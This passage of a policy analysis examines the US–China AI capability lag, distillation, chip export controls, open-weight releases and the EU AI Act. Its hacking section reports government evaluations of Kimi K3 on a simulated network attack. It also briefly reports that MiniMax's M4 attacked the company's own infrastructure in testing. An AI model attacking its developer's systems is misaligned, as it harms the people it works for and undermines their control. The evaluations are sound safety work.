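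Europe has an advantage over China in this strategy because its companies can buy the leading American models when they come out instead of copying them. Its diffusion delay is therefore close to the time between a model's completion and its release. American limits that slowed research or postponed releases would delay European customers too, without giving Europe its own model industry. A second mover faces a greater danger if the leader stops selling its best models abroad, or gets so far ahead that switching to a competitor means accepting a much worse model, even if the law makes switching easy.

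## How far Chinese AI developers are behind, and why

European companies can buy the leading American models as soon as they go on sale. American developers try to keep Chinese companies from using their models, so China relies mostly on its own. Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones.

### Measuring the lag in months

Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have built every model that led the index since 2023. A Chinese model's lag is roughly how much earlier an American model reached the same score.

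For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded this model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran its own tests in hacking, programming, science and mathematics. CAISI estimated the model's ability from the tasks it solved and their difficulty. A 400-point difference on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91% of them.

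*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the release of a model's weights a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Source | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
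| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |

The figures for open-weight models are a reasonable guide to China's lag because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. The Kimi models come from Moonshot, a Beijing company. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed models when its weights came out in December. But according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models private. If so, open-weight figures will increasingly overstate the lag.

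The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December because no better open-weight model had come out in between.

Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is more favourable to China. It concludes that the gap between the two countries' top models "has closed almost completely", but warns that benchmarks are becoming less reliable. Business Today (2026) puts this gap at 2.7% in March, with Anthropic's best model ahead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October and called this the lowest on record. The two reports can both be right only if they use different measures.

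A percentage lead is hard to interpret. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have been 8 points behind on average in 2026, a gap it compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, so an improvement that users would notice immediately raises the score by only about 5%.

### Why the estimates disagree

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and observers reached very different conclusions about it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest American models in tests of front-end coding (the parts of a website or app that users see). According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute believed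 that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Kimi K3 looked weaker when others tested it on harder work. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest American models. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind, and more likely six. He noted that Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than the American models needed.

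Developers can also tune a model for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private testing than in DeepSeek's own report. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because private tests may also be harder.

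CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 depend a lot on the choice of test. The American models ran with some safeguards switched off so that they would not refuse tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford school mathematics contest | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
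| Rewriting a program in another language (private) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All of the models solve nearly every school mathematics problem, so an average that includes many tests this easy for them will show a small gap. On the private programming test, GLM-5.2 failed 58% of the hidden checks and Mythos Preview failed 20%.

A small difference between two models on short questions can become a large one on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 61% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 36%. Models can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker, but it helps explain why Kimi K3 could look level with American models in one test and far behind in another.

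Mozilla calculates that a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. It assumes that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, so open models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR later estimated that task length doubles every 3.6 months for the leading models, which would raise the ratio to 2.3 and mean that open models were not catching up.

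Faster progress also makes each month of lag matter more. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 145 on Epoch AI's index and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, a gap of nine points. The average gap for open-weight models since January 2026 has been almost as wide, at eight points, even though the lag has fallen to four months from an earlier average of seven. Epoch had found that the frontier was advancing by 14 points a year. Eight points would take about seven months at that rate, so the leaders have probably sped up since then. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3 when he wrote that "the months are denser now".

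These measures are imprecise. Epoch's confidence interval for DeepSeek V3.2 runs from 141 to 147, a range equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Using a different index, a commenter on one estimate of the lag put Kimi K3.1 Pro six months behind, about three times as far as Raschka did.

All of these figures leave out unreleased models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, argued in January that the gap might be widening because American companies kept so many of their models private, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so what matters is the difference in how long each side holds its models before release. If Anthropic held a model for three months and Moonshot held an equally capable one for one month, a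 public lag of two months would mean a real lag of four.

A fair estimate is that released Chinese models are four to six months behind released American ones on a broad mix of tasks. The lag is shorter on the tasks that are easiest to test and longer on private programming tests. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the lag between their best models, including unreleased ones, is longer than the lag between released models.

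### How knowledge and chips reach China

Knowledge spreads fastest through published papers and open code. A Chinese researcher can read an American paper the day it appears and can often run the code. But companies publish little about how they train their best models, so papers mostly contain general ideas.

Developers can sometimes learn enough from a rival's product to build their own version. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released its first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, but it did not explain how it had trained them. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later. Its researchers knew from OpenAI's release that the approach worked, much as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

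Hiring gives Chinese developers knowledge that papers leave out. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. One person knows only part of how a large laboratory works, and the details go out of date, but experience in choosing research problems stays useful for longer. Yao thinks China is short of that experience. He told the Beijing conference at which Tang spoke that Chinese researchers were experts at getting the most out of a few chips, but that "what's still missing is a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

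#### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, passes on the stronger model's skills without repeating the research that produced them. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese developers distilling American models against the owners' terms. Distillation can start as soon as developers have access to a new model, but they still need chips and a capable model of their own to train.

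Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and that OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation saves Chinese companies the work of building their own training data, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it a "back door" the laboratories depend on. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and wants the US government to act against distillation, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

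Some of the best evidence that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models is a delay at Z.ai, which had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective American safeguards were partly to blame. A company that depended very little on American models would not be delayed by such safeguards. However, the explanation comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

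DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its training data from the web would have included some text written by AI. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because training on either kind of text can make one model behave like another.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the American models in *post-training*, when a developer teaches a model to answer questions and carry out tasks, than in *pre-training*, the earlier and far more expensive stage when the model learns from huge amounts of text. We would expect this pattern from distillation, which mainly helps with post-training.

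The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. Public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave a developer training on their outputs with few good answers to learn from. But GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, so this explanation cannot apply to every Chinese model.

Chinese researchers can also use American models as assistants, to write code or analyse experiments. Anthropic counts this as a separate way its competitors benefit. Using the models this way speeds up their research on any subject, including methods that American companies have never tried.

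#### Chips and stolen weights

Chips let Chinese developers do their own research and use what they have copied. Some developers buy chips legally when Washington allows it, and others rent time on chips in foreign data centres. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The Business Times, citing the New York Times, reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

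Smugglers supply chips that Chinese companies can neither buy nor rent. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to catch up, and a thief could run the model with far fewer chips than it took to train. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND report, writes that the leading American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state and would probably need help.

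### What the United States does to lengthen the delay

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, but a second set of rules in October 2023 restricted most of those too. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, another chip designed for China, but it let sales resume a few months later. In late 2025 it approved sales of the much more powerful H200. By then the Chinese government was reportedly urging some companies to pause their purchases and use domestic chips.

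Until November 2026 the rules covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips that go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. They also need one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

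Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to foreign compute. After GLM-5.5's first delay, Z.ai had hoped to release the model by the end of 2026, but the rule could push it into 2027.

The rule may already have reduced demand for chips in Asia. Data centres there have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Rental prices also change for other reasons, so the price drop is weak evidence.

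American developers, meanwhile, have made distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* calls the combination of the two measures a sudden threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on, and Ahmed's forecast of a lag of up to nine months is based on the same combination. No published measurement of the lag can yet show the effect of the new rule. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule took effect, and models trained under it may not appear for months.

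### How much compute China has

Estimates of the compute gap vary widely, partly because they compare different things. Parrack estimates a ratio of about 9 to 1 between the United States and China as a whole, but only about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. Anthropic cites a study that projects a national ratio of about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its controls. Lin Junyang, who was the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January conference that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones.

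Lin's range is much higher than Parrack's figure for individual laboratories, which may be because Lin was thinking of the compute left for research. He said that meeting customers' daily demand took up most of the compute at Chinese companies, whereas OpenAI was putting huge resources into its next generation of models. Suppose two companies each need 8 units of compute to serve their customers. If one has 35 units and the other has 10, the first has 3.5 times as much compute in total but 13.5 times as much left for research.

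China's own chip production is much smaller than America's. An analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This percentage could halve even if Huawei's production doesn't fall, because Nvidia's is growing so fast. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for American labs. Anthropic adds that Chinese chipmakers have no access to the most advanced machines for printing circuits and cannot make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. China has plenty of electricity, so its computing power is limited mainly by the supply of good chips.

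### Did the controls slow China or make it more efficient?

Some critics of export controls argue that the controls have forced Chinese developers to do more with less. Epoch AI's data provides some evidence of this. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, from July 2025, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, took about the same amount of compute to train, but Alibaba's model scored 145 and OpenAI's scored 140. OpenAI's best model that summer, GPT-5, scored 150, but Epoch speculatively estimates that it used about 14 times as much compute as Qwen3-235B Thinking.

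More recently, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Smaller models need less computing power to run, which matters most to companies short of chips.

These comparisons probably make Chinese developers look more efficient than they are. If a company trains its model on the answers of an American model, a practice called distillation, its compute total leaves out the compute the American company used. A harder crackdown on distillation would therefore also test how efficient Chinese training is without it.

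Anthropic argues that efficiency cannot replace compute, because researchers discover better methods by running experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them. An American company can also adopt a method that a Chinese competitor publishes and apply it to many more chips. This is a strong argument that American companies will lead, but a weaker one that controls will keep Chinese developers far behind, since even a laboratory with fewer chips gets closer if it can copy the results.

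Chinese researchers mostly agree that the shortage hurts. At the January conference, speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20%. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy more chips have a reason to emphasise the shortage, but Moonshot's private forecast of slower releases is further evidence of harm.

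It is harder to tell whether the controls sped up China's own chip industry. The Chinese government was investing heavily in the industry years before 2022, and it urged companies to use domestic chips even after Washington approved H200 exports to China. Beijing therefore seems to want independence from American suppliers whether or not it can buy from them. But the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to accept worse chips, which brought Huawei customers it might otherwise have struggled to win.

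Domestic chips such as Huawei's could ease the problem Lin described even if they remain worse than Nvidia's. If Chinese companies can serve their customers on domestic chips, they can keep more of their American chips for research.

Access to chips does not by itself determine how far behind a developer is. Amazon has far better access to advanced chips than Moonshot, yet its Ergo model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Amazon was aiming for a cheap model, though, and not necessarily for the best one it could build.

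The export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but they have made up some of the loss with better methods and some with distillation and foreign data centres. The controls may strengthen Huawei in the longer term, but it still makes far too few chips to replace American ones.

### Which channels would dry up if American laboratories slowed

Distillation would lose its value fastest, because a developer can learn from another model's answers only while they are better than its own model's. American papers would also contain fewer new results, though Chinese researchers would still have a large backlog to read and try out.

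If a laboratory slowed its releases but not its research, Chinese developers could not distill its newest models, but it would have more unreleased work for spies to steal or for staff who moved to China to disclose. If it slowed its research too, a theft would yield less but could still give Chinese developers whatever lead the laboratory had left.

People would still change jobs. Details of the latest training methods would soon no longer be new to Chinese developers, but a researcher who had managed a very large project at OpenAI would be useful to Tencent even if OpenAI had not advanced for a year. American models would also remain useful as research assistants until Chinese models were equally good.

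Chinese companies would keep the chips they already own, and Huawei would go on making more. If American companies cut their research spending, they would need fewer chips, which might make chips cheaper for other buyers. Smugglers and foreign data centres would then have more to offer Chinese customers, unless the United States strictly enforced its chip controls.

Moonshot's forecast implies that losing foreign compute would at least halve its rate of progress, if its releases bring equal improvements. This estimate is rough, and it does not separate the effect on Moonshot's own research from the effect on what it learns from American models, because distillation also needs chips. Still, it suggests that the chip rules in force during an American slowdown would strongly affect the outcome. With the November rule in place, Chinese developers would have less to copy and less compute for their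 own research. If Washington relaxed the rule to win China's agreement to a joint slowdown, those developers could use the extra chips to replace some of what they no longer learned from American models.

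## Releasing model weights to reduce the value of a lead

A lead in AI earns money only while customers cannot get something nearly as good for much less. A follower whose model is not good enough to sell at a high price can try to reduce that income by publishing the model's weights, so that anyone with enough computers can run it. This needs no law or treaty, and it could slow the leader if lower revenue left less money for research.

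### What a free substitute does to revenue

Suppose a leading company spends $5 billion developing a model that customers will use for twelve months. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The company earns $1 billion a month from the model until somebody releases the weights of an equally good one. After that it has to cut its price and earns $200 million a month. If the substitute appears after m months, the company's revenue in billions of dollars is

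1.0 × m + 0.2 × (12 − m) = 2.4 + 0.8m

| Months before a free substitute appears | Revenue | Left after development costs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $8.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 6 | $7.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 4 | $5.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 2 | $4.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |

In this example, which uses invented figures, each month before a free equivalent is released is worth $800 million to the leader, and a model loses money if the equivalent arrives within about three months. The leader would earn about $4.1 billion in revenue if the equivalent arrived as quickly as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka put 64 days behind, and $7.0 billion if it took as long as Amazon's Ergo, at 175 days.

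The price of using a model falls towards the cost of running it. Revenue in the example stays above zero because running free weights still requires chips and electricity.

The example also leaves out the leader's next model. Customers who always want the best model will have switched to it before a substitute for the old one arrives, so the leader loses only those who are content with an older model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since AI agents took off in 2025, compared with every 120 days in the period before. An open model took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, long enough for nearly three new releases at that rate. Releasing more often protects the leader's prices, but it also gives followers newer models to distill.

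### From Llama to Kimi

Meta was the first large company to try this with a series of strong language models, starting with LLaMA in February 2023. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, says one commercial motive is that big companies want to "commoditize their complements". A complement is something people use together with a company's own product. Meta sells advertising, so it gains if no supplier can charge it a high price for the AI in its apps.

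Meta's early models were weak substitutes for OpenAI's. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, Llama 2 scored 40 in 2023 against 76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, but by then OpenAI was selling the better GPT-4o.

Chinese developers then became the main source of strong open models. DeepSeek's R1 frightened investors in January 2025, and technology shares fell before recovering. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think the models of summer 2026 are different because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

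*Two Loops*, Luong's (2026) paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2025. By the end of that year, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. That count probably includes many compressed copies, so it overstates how much outsiders have improved Qwen.

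Mozilla reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek displaced Google as the most requested developer on OpenRouter, and that eight of the top ten models there by tokens processed were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. OpenRouter's users go there to compare models, so they probably care more about price than most customers do. But Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI was selling to developers at the end of March. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, put Chinese open models at a third of all language-model use worldwide, but they give no source, and the figure is hard to check because most use goes through companies' own apps.

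Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though they scored the same on one index. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much. It also calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen to about a sixtieth of what it was 45 months earlier, halving every seven or eight months. Open weights must have contributed, because they let many hosts compete to sell the same model, but better chips and algorithms would have cut the price a good deal anyway.

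Very low prices may not last. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level, the first list-price increase Mozilla recorded for an open model.

### Have the leaders lost money?

Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly while these substitutes were appearing. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that it has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025, when it put its coding agent on general sale. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary of the company's stock-market listing documents, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Kimi K3 came out, but one slower quarter is weak evidence of a link, and Mowshowitz thought growth was probably picking up again.

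Investment held up too. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, the year of R1's release, and would spend more than $400 billion in 2026.

Free models can cost the leaders money even while their revenue grows. If demand tripled in the invented example, a company with a two-month head start would earn $12 billion. That is more than the $8.8 billion it would earn from an eight-month head start without the growth, but less than the $26.4 billion it would earn from an eight-month head start with the growth. Anthropic has also been unusually successful at selling coding agents, so weaker developers may have suffered more.

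Customers have reasons to keep paying for closed models. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on the benchmarks they chose. In Mozilla's survey, half of developers used both open and closed models, and the share of projects that reached production was 12 percentage points lower for those with open models. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of good tools for running open models.

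There is no sign yet that open weights have reduced the leaders' research budgets. Anthropic could become more vulnerable, because it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, six times the cash it held. It can pay for that only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep expecting it to grow.

### Feedback from users

Luong argues that open release also speeds up Chinese developers' own progress, through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, outsiders download a model, adapt it and publish the result for others to build on. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a video-captioning model that ByteDance had adapted from one of Alibaba's. In the physical loop, factories and robot makers use small models and collect data that can train better ones. Small models do not need the most advanced chips, so American export controls would barely affect this loop.

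The evidence for the physical loop is thin. A factory that downloads a model does not need to send anything back to the developer, whereas a company that runs a closed service can see how customers use it. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year, but the example does not show that anyone trained a better model on the factory's data. Luong also notes that Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data, and that Tang Jie of Z.ai has called the country's good data "fragmented and scattered".

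If the loop does work, it supports Ding's view that wide use matters more than a lead in the best models.

### What release costs the follower

Once a model's weights are public, its developer has to compete with companies that can sell access to it without paying for training or research. Chinese developers cannot easily make up the lost revenue at home because, according to Ngai and Leung, China's software market is about a quarter the size of America's and companies there prefer to build their own tools.

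Moonshot has tried to recover some of the money through its licence. According to Lambert's summary, Kimi K3's terms require a company that sells access to the model to make a separate agreement once it passes $20 million in revenue. Meta's recent Muse Spark Open has a similar condition. DeepSeek uses a standard permissive licence and asks for no payment. Lambert warns that much of this has not been tested in court.

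A company that publishes its weights also helps its competitors at home. DeepSeek built one of the smaller versions of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen and claimed that this version could beat an OpenAI model. China as a whole may gain when its labs share work this way, but Alibaba's shareholders may not, so the government has more reason to favour open release than the companies do.

American laboratories can also learn from open models. Luong credits R1 with popularising very large *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only the relevant part of the network for each request and are now standard among the leaders. Gan's equation leaves out this flow of ideas from the follower to the leader.

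Many of the users who save money from open models are American. Airbnb runs customer-service chatbots on Qwen, and one investor quoted by Luong roughly estimates, without survey data, that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Lower prices reduce income for Anthropic and OpenAI but also reduce costs for American companies that use AI. The United States therefore loses less from open models than its leading laboratories do.

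### What companies and Beijing say they want

The companies mostly talk about attracting customers. Chloe Fang, a Chinese founder in video generation whom Ngai and Leung interviewed, says firms use open source "as a global hook to attract global users" and release better closed models later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the model as an advance in "open intelligence" and compares its coding scores with those of American models. Neither Fang nor the blog post mentions reducing American revenue.

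The Chinese government's plans support open-source AI for other reasons, which Luong describes as spreading AI through the economy and depending less on foreign software. The government's 2017 AI plan promoted open-source platforms, and Luong traces the same policy through the 2021 five-year plan and the 2025 AI Plus plan. The cities of Beijing and Hangzhou and Guangdong province have put millions into open-source AI, and the state subsidises the use of models that are already cheap.

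China's support for open models has limits. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi then turned to keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Earlier that month, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

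Any damage to American laboratories' income therefore looks like a side effect, or at least an aim that nobody has put in writing. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or was forced into it, but necessity probably played a large part. A company short of chips cannot serve many foreign customers itself, so it loses less than OpenAI would by letting others host its model.

### Alibaba closes a model and Amazon opens one

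On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights private. According to a Korean summary of the launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Alibaba had published the weights of only one earlier Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, three months before. The launch was therefore a smaller break with the past than *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) suggests by contrasting it with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba still plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly.

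Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max but still cut its input price by 25%, to $1.50 per million tokens, and says the average cost of a task on an internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Because the weights are private, customers must buy access from Alibaba instead of from a cheaper host. Alibaba gave up little influence over American prices by closing the model, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was already free to download and beat Qwen4-Max by 67.2 to 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents.

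Two weeks later, Amazon did the opposite and released the weights of Ergo. Matt Wood, a senior executive in its cloud business, said there was a gap for a capable open model from a trusted American organisation (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). Fried notes that Amazon can give the model away and still earn money by running it in its own data centres. Lambert attributes the same motive to Meta, with advertising in place of cloud computing. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models, so it has little reason to want Anthropic's business to collapse.

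In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) compares Ergo with other models on public tests and on private ones that it kept out of training.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

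A customer with ordinary coding work could reasonably switch to either open model. A customer who wants an agent to finish very long tasks still has to pay Anthropic or a company like it. Free models may therefore take the cheaper part of the market while the leaders keep the part where they can charge the most.

### Hacking skills and the risk of new rules

A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July, British and American government evaluators gave the model a foothold in a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports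 that the British institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
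| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The model still did well at ordinary coding, and Moonshot reported a Terminal-Bench 4.0 score within a point of Claude Opus 5.5's. The cuts therefore probably had little commercial cost. They probably also did little for security, since attackers could download the DeepSeek model instead. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. If every developer followed that principle, new open models could be as dangerous as the most dangerous one already available, but not more dangerous.

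Some Chinese developers now withhold more from public release. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and offers them only to selected Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had broken published encryption schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure. DeepSeek has adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

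Open release becomes riskier as followers catch up, because a model good enough to take the leader's customers is also likely to be good at finding software flaws. Governments may then intervene. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts expect Beijing to tighten its own rules. A ban on publishing weights would mainly affect followers and protect the prices of companies that already keep their weights private.

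## European rules on American AI

The European Union is behind both the United States and China in building AI models, but it can set conditions for entering its market because American companies want to sell to its 450 million people. If those conditions slowed American research, Europe would have slowed the leader without needing its consent, but if they only delayed sales, Europeans would get the same models later while American research continued at the same pace.

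### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task. Developers must document how these models work, summarise the training data and follow EU copyright law. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies these rules to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

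Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is normally classed as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The European Commission can change this threshold, and it can add a model that used less compute if the model is equally capable or influential.

Epoch AI listed 33 models above the threshold in mid-2025. Twenty-six were American, four were Chinese, two came from the French company Mistral and one came from Saudi Aramco. Many of the compute estimates are rough because Epoch had to infer them from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch's own checks.

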